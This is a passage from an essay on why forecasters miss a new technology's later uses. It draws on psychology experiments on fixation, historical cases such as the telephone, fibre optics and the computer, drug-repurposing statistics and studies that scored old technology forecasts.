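Roberts's mistake resembles what psychologists call *functional fixedness*, the difficulty of seeing a new use for an object while thinking of its usual one. In the classic test, Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that it would burn. The best solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People found this solution less often and more slowly when the tacks were in the box than when the box was empty.

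German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, turned this into a game. Children had some building blocks, a box and a few useless objects to help a toy bear reach a toy lion on a high shelf. A tower of blocks was too short unless the child turned the box over and built on top of it. The experimenters put the objects in the box for some children and beside it for others. The first experiment had only ten children in each group, so the researchers repeated it with 100 children in all.

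| Age | Used the box as a step when it had held the objects | Used it when it had stood empty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 65% |
| 7 | 18% | 89% |

Seeing the box used as a container made no difference to the five-year-olds, but most of the seven-year-olds who saw this failed the task. German and Defeyter think that young children count any use a person has for an object as its function, while older children think its function is what it was made for. Knowing more about boxes made the older children worse at this task, but only when they had just been reminded what boxes are for.

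Functional fixedness also occurs in societies with few specialised tools. German and Barrett (2005), in *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture*, found it among Shuar adolescents in the Ecuadorian Amazon. But Munoz Rubke et al. (2018), in *Functional fixedness in tool use*, concluded that its effects are "more limited than previously assumed". In their study, people with a good intuitive grasp of physics or good motor skills were less prone to it, while creativity made no difference.

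The candle problem has a more basic weakness as a model of forecasting. Duncker told people the goal and they had to find an object that would serve it, whereas a forecaster starts with the object and has to find the goals, without being told that there is an unsolved problem. Functional fixedness therefore best explains missed uses when a technology arrives with an official purpose, as the ARPANET did. It applies less well to AI in 2016, which already had many purposes.

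### Structured imagination and design fixation

Some experiments are open-ended, which makes them more like the forecaster's task. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward published a study in which people drew animals from an imaginary planet. Most of the animals had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, even when he asked people to use their wildest imagination. He called this *structured imagination*, the tendency to build new ideas out of the features of familiar ones.

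In a later test, 45 of 71 students who drew such an animal named at least one Earth animal that had influenced them. The animals they named tended to be the ones that other students listed most often when asked to name any twenty animals. In *Creative Cognition*, Birdsell gave people a similar drawing task and also found that they relied on what they knew.

*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that the materials used in this research themselves prompt people to think of familiar examples. Someone who hears the word "animal" naturally thinks of a dog. The objection is fair when the results are used to measure how imaginative people are. But the same effect is a danger in forecasting, because a question such as "What will AI do for transport?" also prompts people to think of familiar examples.

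*Design fixation* is the tendency to copy features of an example into one's own design. David Jansson and Steven Smith first demonstrated it in 1991, in work Smith describes in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*. They asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a cheap spill-proof coffee cup, and first showed half of them a sample design. Those students were far more likely to repeat the sample's features, including its faults. The sample coffee cup had a mouthpiece and a leaky straw, and students who had seen it used them even though the instructions forbade both. Professional engineers showed the same tendency in a further experiment.

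Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, measured the effect with 94 students. The students had twenty minutes to invent new toys and another twenty to invent creatures for an uninhabited planet. Fifty of them first looked at three examples for a minute and a half. The three example toys all used a ball, involved vigorous exercise and had electronic parts, and the three example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail.

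| Feature shared by the examples | Share of ideas with it, no examples seen | Share of ideas with it, examples seen |
|---|---|---|
| Toy uses a ball | 11% | 31% |
| Toy involves vigorous exercise | 23% | 39% |
| Toy has electronics | 30% | 35% |
| Creature has antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Creature has a tail | 15% | 37% |
| Creature has four legs | 14% | 19% |

The difference for electronics was small enough to be due to chance. The examples only partly shaped people's ideas, since more than two thirds of the toys still had no ball. Both groups produced about three ideas per task, so the students who had seen examples would not have noticed any shortage. A forecaster with a long list of uses may likewise not notice that it is narrow.

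In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues gave people an unrelated 23-minute task between seeing the examples and inventing, but this did not significantly weaken the effect. In a third, they told people to make their ideas very different from the examples, and this did not weaken it either. Asking a committee to "think beyond self-driving cars" may therefore help less than its chair hopes.

Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much harm it does. In *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) point out that examples usually contain obvious ideas, which people would have produced anyway. People who see those ideas at the start can no longer count them as their own, so they cover fewer kinds of solution for purely statistical reasons. In an earlier test, the researchers gave examples to half the participants at the start and to the other half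 after twenty minutes. The first half covered fewer categories of solution. Perttula and Liikkanen also suspect that some copying is deliberate, because an engineer with a part that works has no reason to invent another.

Another doubt is that, in experiments where people who saw an example recorded fewer ideas, they may have done so because each idea took longer to draw. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2017) reanalysed three studies in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*. In two of them, people without an example recorded more ideas in words alone, while those with a detailed example drew more detailed ideas. This is a good reason to distrust a simple count of ideas, but it does not explain why people copy a leaky straw from an example.

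The broadest evidence comes from *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), a review of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples. Their ideas fell into fewer categories but were more novel. Examples can thus help someone explore one kind of solution in more depth. That may suit a designer, who needs one good design, better than a forecaster, who needs to cover many kinds of use.

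### What fits the error best

Of these causes, structured imagination and design fixation come closest to explaining why a use is missing from a list, because people in those experiments, like forecasters, had to come up with their own answers to an open-ended question. Availability better explains why forecasters give too much or too little weight to a use they have named. Anchoring, in the strict sense, applies to the numerical estimates in a forecast.

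Smith suggests a mechanism that would connect several of these results. Each time a person recalls something, it becomes easier to recall again, and other items become relatively harder to recall. A forecaster would therefore tend to keep recalling the same uses, even with others still in memory. As an illustration, suppose ten uses are written on ten tickets in a hat, and each ticket drawn goes back with ten extra copies. After the first draw, the chance that the next ticket names a new use is 9 in 20, or 45 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without the copies. If the second ticket does name a new use and also goes back with ten copies, the chance that the third names another is only 8 in 30, or about 27 per cent.

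Perttula and Liikkanen agree that fixation probably depends more on which ideas people can bring to mind than on what they know. But they doubt that simple competition between memories explains all the findings, and think that an example may instead change how people understand the problem. If competition is the cause, a break should help, as Smith recommends. If the example has changed how people understand the problem, they may do better with several very different examples. Perttula and Liikkanen expect that this would make this kind of fixation fairly easy to avoid.

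None of the experiments described here asked people to forecast the uses of a new technology. The design experiments randomly assigned people to see examples or not, so they are good evidence that examples can narrow the range of ideas people produce, but poor evidence of how large the effect would be on a committee that works for months and can consult outsiders. The experiments also measured originality, whereas a forecast has to be right. An imagined alien with four legs is unoriginal, but there is no correct answer to compare it with. Many future uses of a technology will resemble present ones, so an unoriginal forecast can be right.

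A direct test would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could tell several hundred people what a new technology can do, show a random half of them one current use, and ask everyone to list others. They could compare the breadth of the lists immediately, but would have to wait about ten years to learn which group had named more of the uses that became important.

### Causes in institutions

A committee's final list may be narrow even if every member thinks freely, because existing uses, unlike untried ones, have people whose income, job or legal duty depends on them. The case for institutional causes rests mostly on this argument and a few historical examples, and the evidence is better for some causes than for others.

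**Expertise** is the explanation with the most experimental support. Perttula and Liikkanen describe studies in which the design researcher Terry Purcell and colleagues observed fixation only when the example used principles from the designer's own field. If the same is true of forecasting, specialists will be most strongly drawn to the uses they know how to build.

A committee's way of agreeing may narrow the list further. Suppose that a certain use occurs to each of seventeen specialists with a probability of one in five, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them thinks of it is

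1 − 0.8¹⁷ ≈ 0.98

but the chance that it occurs to nine or more, a majority, is less than 0.3 per cent. A panel that keeps only what most members had in mind would almost always drop this use, although somebody in the room had almost certainly thought of it. Real specialists read the same papers, so their ideas are not independent and the first figure is too high. Still, anyone judging a committee's forecast should ask for the long list from which it chose. The published one cannot show whether members missed a use or voted it down.

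**Research funding** influences forecasts by affecting which projects forecasters can see. Anyone who expects each use to take years of work, as the 2016 panel did, will look among projects already under way, which exist because somebody paid for them. The ARPANET plan shows a more direct influence. ARPA (now DARPA) was paying for duplicated software, and the plan promised to reduce that cost, whereas the lack of electronic mail did not add to anyone's costs. This is one case, and Roberts may well have chosen the same priorities without a sponsor to persuade.

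Existing regulators may have a similar influence. The first White House report on AI used automated vehicles and drones as its worked example, and the United States already had a safety agency for cars and another for aircraft. Legislators in many countries also dealt with autonomous vehicles before they turned to AI in general. This is evidence of how legislators spent their time, but only indirect evidence about forecasts, because driverless cars needed new laws in any case.

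The experiment with famous names suggests a plausible way for press coverage to influence forecasts. A use that appears in the newspapers every week will seem more important than an equally promising one that does not. But reporters also write about what experts tell them, so forecasts may influence coverage just as much. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to check whether coverage rose before forecasters changed their lists, and rule out a common cause such as a successful demonstration.

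These influences can reinforce one another when committees read each other's work. The AI100 study helped shape the White House workshops, so the workshop participants started with the study's examples. Smith expects a similar effect within a brainstorming group, where each member's ideas act as examples for the rest. He suggests alternating between working alone and working together, though he infers this from experiments on individuals.

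### Signs of an anchored forecast

A reader can check a forecast for signs of these effects before knowing whether it comes true. The checks below are based on the experiments and cases above, but each sign can have another cause.

| Sign | How to check | When it may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Uses come before capabilities | Look for a statement of what the technology can do that names no job | The technology has a single purpose, as an aircraft engine does |
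| The list matches current products, industries or ministries | Next to each use, write the product, trade or department that already dealt with it | The client asked about those sectors |
| The technology improves but the list stays the same | Compare the uses given for the first year and the last | Something other than cost or performance holds new uses back |
| One use supplies most of the examples | See whether the job estimates, ethical questions and proposed rules all concern the same use | The forecast is about that use alone |
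| Several reports agree | Check whether they share members, workshops or sources | They reached the same list separately |
| There is no entry for other uses | Look for a *catch-all*, the entry "all other uses" at the end of a list, with a probability or weight | The forecast claims to cover only the uses it names |

The 2016 AI100 report shows several of these signs. Five of its eight domains (transportation, healthcare, education, public safety and employment) correspond closely to US government departments, and none of the eight was a catch-all. The committee had asked about life in a North American city, which explains much of the match with government departments but not the lack of a catch-all, since city-dwellers could also be expected to find uses outside the eight.

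A missing catch-all category, such as "other uses", is the easiest sign to overlook, because people who read an incomplete list tend to underestimate what it leaves out. Experiments with diagrams of possible car faults have shown this. A catch-all with a token weight is little better. If a forecaster gives "other uses" 2 per cent of a technology's future value, a reader should ask how the forecaster chose that figure, because it may be only a small adjustment from zero.

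## Why a new technology's later uses are hard to see early

Even a forecaster without the mental habits that psychologists describe would miss many of a technology's later uses, because some of the facts that determine them do not exist when the technology appears. Rosenberg argued this in 1996, using the histories of the steam engine, the railway, the telephone, radio, the computer and the laser. He thought "ignorance" often described the forecaster's position better than "uncertainty", because nobody at the time could have put even rough probabilities on the possible uses. He gave five reasons for this.

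### A poor first version

ENIAC, an electronic computer that American engineers finished in 1945, was more than 100 feet long and contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes, which burned out much as light bulbs do. If tubes fail independently and one dead tube can spoil a calculation, then

average time between breakdowns = average life of a tube ÷ number of tubes

If each vacuum tube lasts 10,000 hours, which is more than a year of constant use, a machine with about 18,000 tubes breaks down every 33 minutes on average. ENIAC's engineers made their tubes last much longer by running them well below their rated power, but they still lost one every day or two.

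Before 1950, the prevailing view was that a few computers would meet the whole world's demand. Rosenberg partly defends those who held it, because they may well have been right about the demand for machines like ENIAC. They did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become, or what people would then do with them. Trend extrapolation could not have helped them much, because the handful of machines that existed were too few to show a trend.

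The first version of a technology that a forecaster sees is usually among the worst that will be sold. Rosenberg cites surveys showing that American companies spent about 80 per cent of their research and development money on improving existing products. He also describes how the video recorder began as equipment for television stations. Some American developers and their Japanese competitors both knew that households might buy one, but the Japanese firms were more confident that they could engineer one that was cheap enough.

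Sometimes people have to improve their own understanding as well as the machine. Doctors could see inside the body with CT and MRI scanners well before they knew what many of the images meant for a diagnosis.

### A missing complement

In the late 1950s, the physicist Charles Townes asked Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, to patent the idea of the laser. By his account, the patent lawyers refused at first because "optical waves had never been of any importance to communications". Light had indeed been useless for carrying telephone calls, because engineers had no good way to guide it over long distances.

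Optical fibre existed, and doctors were soon using short lengths of it to look inside the stomach, but the glass absorbed too much light. Engineers measure the loss in decibels per kilometre:

share of light left = 10^(−loss × distance ÷ 10)

Optical fibre in the early 1960s lost roughly 1,000 decibels per kilometre, so one ten-billionth of the light remained after 100 metres. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham, engineers at a British telephone laboratory, argued that impurities caused most of the loss and that a fibre losing 20 decibels per kilometre would be good enough for telephone lines. Such a fibre delivers 1 per cent of the light after a kilometre. The American glass company Corning made one in 1970.

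The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre cable across the Atlantic, in 1988, could carry 40,000, and the cables of the early 1990s nearly 1.5 million. Rosenberg found an otherwise excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry that did not discuss fibre, although Corning's fibre was already eleven years old. Its author could have learned about fibre from people in the glass industry.

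A complement can also come from a trade with no obvious connection to the technology. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996) describes how American aircraft designers of the 1930s had to choose between retracting the wheels into the aircraft and covering them with streamlined "trousers". John Northrop chose trousers because they did not interrupt the structure of his wings and, in early wind-tunnel tests, reduced drag almost as much as retraction did. Retraction became more attractive as aircraft became faster, but the hydraulic cylinders leaked. A rubber ring that an independent inventor had developed while working on car brakes solved the problem. Northrop's choice was sensible given the speeds and seals of 1931, and a study of aircraft alone would not have found the ring.

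### New systems that look like additions to old ones

People often think of a new technology as a way to fill gaps in the old one. Rosenberg reports that in the 1830s and 1840s people thought railways would be built as feeders for the canals, where the land was too hilly for a waterway. In 1915 John Carty, a leading telephone engineer, expected the wireless telephone mainly to extend the wired system to places that wires could not reach.

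Such expectations are often accurate for the first few years. The old system already has customers, and its owners respond to competition by improving it. Some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after the iron steamship had appeared, and they cut the crew a ship needed by at least two thirds. A new technology may therefore be used at first only where the old one does badly.

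The railway example is more complicated than Rosenberg suggests. The merchants who promoted the Liverpool and Manchester Railway (opened 1830) wanted it to compete with the local canals, whose charges they resented. Many people also made the opposite mistake, expecting the railway to replace an older technology that it helped. Odlyzko's *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* (2010) recounts that both supporters and opponents of railways thought they would replace horses. Trains brought more goods and passengers to every station, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way, so the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905. A forecaster therefore has to ask which parts of the old system a new technology will replace and which it will make busier.

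### Uses in other industries

British inventors developed the steam engine in the eighteenth century to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Later engineers improved it until it could drive textile mills and ironworks, and then trains and ships. Before the Civil War, Americans used steam power mainly for transport, which had nothing to do with draining mines. Later still, steam engines generated electricity, which did thousands of jobs that steam could not do directly.

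Computers had a similar effect on air travel. Airlines came to use them to sell seats and train pilots, and aircraft makers used them to design wings. Together with weather satellites, computers also helped airlines find routes that probably saved more than $1 billion of fuel a year worldwide by the 1990s. Rosenberg suggests that computers changed commercial flying at least as much as the industry's own research did.

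Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, explains why inventors rarely see such uses coming. Engineers know their own industry's problems, but they seldom know much about anyone else's. He calls knowledge of other firms and industries "entrepreneurial knowledge" and adds it to the usual calculation of an inventor's expected profit:

expected profit = *V* × *λ* × *K* − *r*

Here *V* is the value the invention could create, *λ* (lambda) is the share of it the inventor can keep, and *r* is the cost of the research. *K* is the inventor's knowledge of those possibilities, and can be read as the probability the inventor gives them. Suppose an invention could create $100 million of value across two industries, the inventor would keep a fifth, and the research costs $5 million. An inventor who is certain of both uses expects a profit of $15 million. One who gives them only a 10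 per cent chance expects to lose $3 million and does not start, although the invention would be worth twenty times the cost of the research.

Once a product is on the market for one purpose, people in other industries can see it, try it and work out what it would do for them. Bresnahan doubts that talking to them beforehand always helps, because the discussion may be too hypothetical for either side to recognise the opportunity. If he is right, a forecaster who interviews hospital managers about an invention they have never seen will learn less than one who brings a working model.

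### Needs that nobody had identified

Guglielmo Marconi, the pioneer of radio, expected his customers to be shipping companies, navies and newspapers that wanted to send private messages where they could not run a wire. Anyone with a receiver could listen in, which was a defect for these customers. Broadcasters later built an industry on the same property. They needed better equipment for transmitting speech and music, but no new scientific principle.

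David Sarnoff, who worked for Marconi's American company, saw that families might want to hear news and music at home by radio. According to Rosenberg, understanding how radio worked and imagining how it could enrich people's lives were very different abilities. He makes a similar point about Sony's Walkman, which combined batteries, magnetic tape and earphones. The parts needed considerable redesign, but he thinks the real breakthrough came when Akio Morita, who ran Sony, noticed that people might like to hear music while walking.

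Rosenberg admits that this is the vaguest of the five reasons. A forecaster can look up the price of a computer or the losses in a fibre, but not a need that people have not yet expressed.

### Doubtful quotations and reasonable mistakes

Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal", and he deliberately chose technologies that became economically important. In a discussion printed with the paper, the economist Luc Soete asked whether historians write about these technologies because their effects were unexpected. A collection of surprising cases can explain how forecasters go wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how often they do.

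Some of the best-known stories are also unreliable. Popular histories often quote a committee of Western Union, the telegraph company, which supposedly called the telephone idea "idiotic" when Alexander Graham Bell offered to sell his patent. Elon University's history of the telephone reprints the report but warns that some people think it is apocryphal. Quartz is similarly careful about the claim that IBM head Thomas Watson saw a world market for only five computers.

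| Story | What weakens it |
|---|---|
| Watson saw a world market for five computers | IBM links the story to a 1953 meeting, where his son said the company had expected five orders for one model and got 18 |
| *The New York Times* suggested only hearing aids as a use for the transistor | Its short report of 1 July 1948 described demonstrations in a radio, a telephone system and a television set |
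| President Hayes asked in 1876 who would ever want a telephone | Hayes did not become president until March 1877 |
| A future leader of broadcasting could think of no regular use for it except Sunday sermons | Rosenberg's source does not name him |
| Bell Labs' lawyers saw no use for the laser in communications | Townes said so himself, but they applied in 1958 for a patent with "communications" in its title |

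The transistor matters most for Rosenberg's argument, because he uses the newspaper report to show how little people expected of it. In a later essay, BBVA OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, he explains that Bell Labs invented the transistor while looking for something to replace the vacuum tube in the telephone system. Its inventors therefore had an important use in mind from the start, though few people foresaw how many transistors a computer would contain.

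Bell's patent is also weak evidence that he was short-sighted. Rosenberg draws that conclusion from its title, which presented the telephone as an improvement in telegraphy. But the patent claimed a method of transmitting "vocal or other sounds", and a title chosen to secure a patent is a poor guide to what an inventor expects.

Western Union's president, William Orton, refused to buy Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in late 1876. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) says this decision made him famous for the worst judgement in American business. But at the time, the telephone worked well only over short distances, and Western Union made its money from messages between cities. The company soon changed its mind and set up a telephone business, which it agreed to give up in 1879 if Bell's company stayed out of telegraphy.

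Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer at Harvard, is harder to excuse. In 1956 he said that if a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". By then Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, had been using a computer for office work for five years, and General Electric was running a payroll on one. ENIAC's designers had left their university in 1946 to build computers for sale, and an insurance company was among their first customers. Commercial uses were evidently difficult to see in the 1940s, but some people saw them.

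Sarnoff's foresight was real too, although popular accounts exaggerate how early it came. They often date his proposal for a "radio music box" to 1915 or 1916. A reply from his superior shows he had suggested something similar by late 1916, but the detailed version that survives is from 1920, when amateurs had been broadcasting music for years. In it he estimated that the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) could sell $75 million worth of sets in three years, and the company sold about $83 million worth from 1922 to 1924. Sarnoff was by then one of its managers, so he was partly predicting the results of his own work.

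The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who also replied to Rosenberg, doubted that people had lacked imagination. Half a century earlier, they had imagined common space travel and governments with total control over their citizens, but few had imagined decentralised computing and communication. He also thought Rosenberg had left out resistance to new technology. Barthélemy Thimonnier, who invented a sewing machine in France, had to flee after a hostile crowd attacked his workshop. A forecaster who is right about what a technology could do and what people would pay for can still be wrong because somebody has the power to stop it.

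### Who made good forecasts about the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected predictions people made about the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War. The good ones came disproportionately from people who were building the business.

Bell himself made one of the best forecasts. In March 1878, when the first commercial exchange was two months old, he wrote from London to the investors in a new telephone company there. He compared the telephone with gas and water, which reached every house through a network of pipes. Telephone wires, he wrote, could run from homes, shops and factories to a central office that would connect any two of them, and later lines would join the offices of different cities. Bell foresaw more by starting from gas pipes than he would have by starting from the telegraph, because telegraph customers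 sent messages through clerks.

Theodore Vail, who had run the Railway Mail Service, became general manager of Bell's company in the same year. History of Computer Communications' *Vail Joins the Bell Telephone Company* reports that he saw what the telephone could become as soon as one of Bell's backers showed him a pair. Vail had experience moving messages around a whole country, whereas most people who saw the device had only watched a demonstration between two rooms. Some of Bell's own backers had at first considered transmitting speech a toy and expected to make their money from telegraph inventions, according to History of Computer Communications' *Alexander Graham Bell and Bell Telephone Co*.

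In 1878 William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, said that Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. Cheap messengers were a sensible reason to expect slower sales in Britain. But Preece treated a telephone call as a substitute for a carried note, so he overlooked conversations that people would never have had by messenger.

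Some outsiders also forecast well. In 1912 S. C. Gilfillan, later known for his studies of invention, predicted that talking pictures and pictures sent by wire would become cheap enough for every home. He expected the "home theatre" by 1930, about two decades too early, but he was right about the use and had a good reason for predicting it.

Pool thought the most successful forecasters combined technical understanding with market analysis, as people had to do if they were raising money and looking for customers. The predictions that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers. Historians and social scientists made few significant predictions about it.

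Unlike outside forecasters, the telephone's builders could make their own forecasts come true. Pool observed that the expectation of cheap, universal service was partly self-fulfilling. Bell's system grew from nearly 600,000 telephones in 1900 to 5.8 million in 1910, largely because its managers built the network they had predicted. The builders are also a selected group, because few historians collect the letters of founders whose companies failed, and those founders may have reasoned just as well.

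A broader study gives less reason to trust experts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technical changes themselves. His results are compatible with Pool's if knowing a technology's customers matters more than knowing how it works, but neither study tests this directly.

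Some of the telephone predictions can't be judged right or wrong. Rayman lists claims that the telephone would end letter-writing, erase regional accents and draw people away from their neighbours, and cites the historian Claude Fischer, who concluded that none of these effects could be proved. Fischer thought Americans had mostly used the telephone to pursue their existing ways of life more vigorously.

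### How often drugs find unplanned uses

Medicine offers a better way to count unexpected uses, because regulators record what each drug was for when it first went on sale. Rosenberg gives the example of beta blockers, which drug companies introduced for two heart conditions and doctors were prescribing for more than twenty by the 1990s. In *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio measured how common such cases are. *Exaptation*, a word from evolutionary biology, means that something acquires a function it did not originally develop for.

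They began with the new drugs that the US regulator approved between 1998 and 2000, except two later withdrawn for safety reasons. Nobody chose these drugs for their surprising histories, which largely answers Soete's objection. They then used a medical database to list every effective use that had appeared by 2013, including "off-label" uses, for which doctors may prescribe a drug without the regulator's approval.

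To decide whether a later use was exaptive, meaning a real departure from the original use, the researchers compared diseases using the standard international classification, which is arranged like a tree. They also examined how each drug worked in the body and how different the two groups of patients were. They ruled out 26 cases in which a scientific publication had connected the use with the drug before the drug went on sale.

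| | Number |
|---|---|
| Drugs | 83 |
| Uses when the drugs first went on sale | 151 |
| Uses that appeared later | 430 |
| Later uses that were exaptive | 179 |
| Drugs with no exaptive use | 46 |

About 42 per cent of the later uses were exaptive. Including the original uses lowers the share to 31 per cent, so even in this industry most uses were planned or close to the plan. More than half the drugs had no exaptive uses, while one had 45, a quarter of the total.

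The most extreme case was thalidomide. A German company introduced it as a sedative in the 1950s, and it soon became notorious for causing severe birth defects. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a leprosy patient who could not sleep because of the pain, and the inflammation causing the pain cleared up. Researchers later found that it also worked against a cancer of the bone marrow. People had about four decades longer to find uses for thalidomide than for most of the other drugs, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

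Nearly all the most important later uses were exaptive. Andriani and colleagues classed about 20 of the 430 later uses as radical, meaning they gave patients a new or much better treatment for a disease that doctors had treated badly or not at all. About 95 per cent of these were exaptive. By these figures, roughly one in ten exaptive uses was radical, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the other later uses. A forecaster who considered only diseases closely related to those each drug already treated would have predicted many of the later uses but almost none of the radical ones.

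These proportions may not carry over to other industries. A drug acts on many processes in the body at once, and doctors can try an approved drug on a new condition without altering it, whereas the steam engine needed decades of redesign before it could pull a train. Soete similarly contrasted the trial and error of drug research with the steadier path of computer chips. The researchers also counted uses, not patients or money. A company may have privately considered a use that it never published, but the researchers looked for signs of this in patents and found that it made little difference.

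### Four questions to ask

A forecaster can turn Rosenberg's reasons into questions to ask about any new technology. The table applies these questions to the computer of 1949, using only facts that a well-informed person could have known that year.

| Question | What a forecaster could have found in 1949 | Uses this points to |
|---|---|---|
| What would change if it were far cheaper? | Offices employed large numbers of clerks to do routine arithmetic | Payroll, billing, insurance records |
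| What complement is missing? | A small, reliable replacement for the vacuum tube, which Bell Labs had announced the year before | Computers in ordinary offices, and inside other machines |
| What system are people fitting it into? | Scientific calculation and punched-card accounting, which both process work in batches | Jobs that need an immediate answer, such as booking a seat |
| Who else has the same problem? | Anyone who keeps long lists and constantly updates them | Airlines, banks, libraries, tax offices |

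The last question is the hardest for a technology's inventors to answer, for the reason Bresnahan gives, so a forecaster should ask people from several other industries and, where possible, show them the technology at work. The missing complement is often easier to find, because engineers tend to know what is holding them back. Kao and Hockham, for example, knew how many decibels of signal loss they needed to remove.

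The table was much easier to fill in with hindsight than it would have been in 1949, and it still leaves out video games and messages between friends. None of the four questions is about what people might enjoy, and they would have been little help with the Walkman. A forecaster can also give plausible answers to them for technologies that never gain a second use. More than half the drugs in the sample had no exaptive use in over a decade, yet an imaginative forecaster could have listed promising uses for every one.

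## How to score an old forecast for what it left out

A forecaster can list plausible future uses for almost any technology, so the best test of a method for making such lists is to score old lists. Researchers have scored hundreds of old technology forecasts, but they have nearly always checked whether the predictions came true, which reveals little about what the forecasters left out.

### What the accuracy studies found

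In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed how all one hundred turned out.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the procedure. Eight judges with experience in a range of scientific fields independently scored each entry from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted an entry as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent passed. The best-rated entries included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated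 included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

Albright also sorted the entries into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50 per cent in any other field. He thinks forecasters did well there because the equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and continued to. That is plausible, but some of the best-rated entries were also very broad. One was "multiple applications" for lasers, with eight listed, from welding to communication. Another was cheap, high-capacity communication, with no mention of what people would use it for.

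Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only two made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods and when they looked less far ahead. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, for reasons the researchers could not find in their data.

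The most favourable result comes from military technology. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked experts to assess predictions for 2020 that several writers had made in the 1990s, on subjects ranging from missiles to electronic warfare. The average accuracy was 0.76. They also found a large difference between forecasts about gathering and processing information and forecasts about physical effects.

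| Study | Forecasts | Who judged them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight technologists | About 45% accurate |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Analysts at a research firm | Quantitative and shorter-range forecasts did better |
| Kott and Perconti | Military forecasts from the 1990s for 2020 | Experts using published information | Average accuracy of 0.76 |
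| Mullins | 435 forecasts from the 1960s to 2000, on technology and five other subjects | Researchers, with a senior analyst checking their work | About 35% came true near the predicted date |

These results can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different standards. Albright's judges could pass a forecast that named the right innovation for the right century, whereas Mullins required the event to happen close to a stated date. Kott and Perconti warn that differences in method can prevent comparisons between groups of assessors.

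Mullins took her forecasts from sixteen documents. The success rate was 49 per cent for quantitative trend analysis, 31 per cent for scenarios and 17 per cent for expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single study that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in 1964, so the gap between methods may partly reflect differences between that old study and the other documents. Some of the RAND forecasts were also odd. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942.

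Mullins concluded that every method beat random guessing, which she estimated would succeed 21 per cent of the time. Her test cannot show this, because she assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence to the contrary. Expert opinion succeeded in 10 of 58 attempts, a lower rate than guessing, but there were too few cases to rule out chance as the reason. Whether expert opinion beats guessing therefore remains an open question.

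### Muehlhauser's reasons for caution

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts looking ten or more years ahead. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, RAND's experts predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

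Forecasters also seldom give probabilities. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each an even chance, but a terrible one if they were 90 per cent sure of each. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list, and they followed it with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the original hundred more than an 83 per cent chance, so they were far too confident.

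We also usually don't know how hard the predictions were. A forecaster can get nearly everything right by predicting only what is obvious. To measure difficulty, we would need to know how ordinary educated people answered the same questions at the time, and Muehlhauser found that their answers are usually unavailable. He was not convinced by the comparisons with random guesses in Mullins and in Fye and colleagues. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since the people behind even the best-known exercises apparently never went back to check their predictions.

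### Hit rate and coverage

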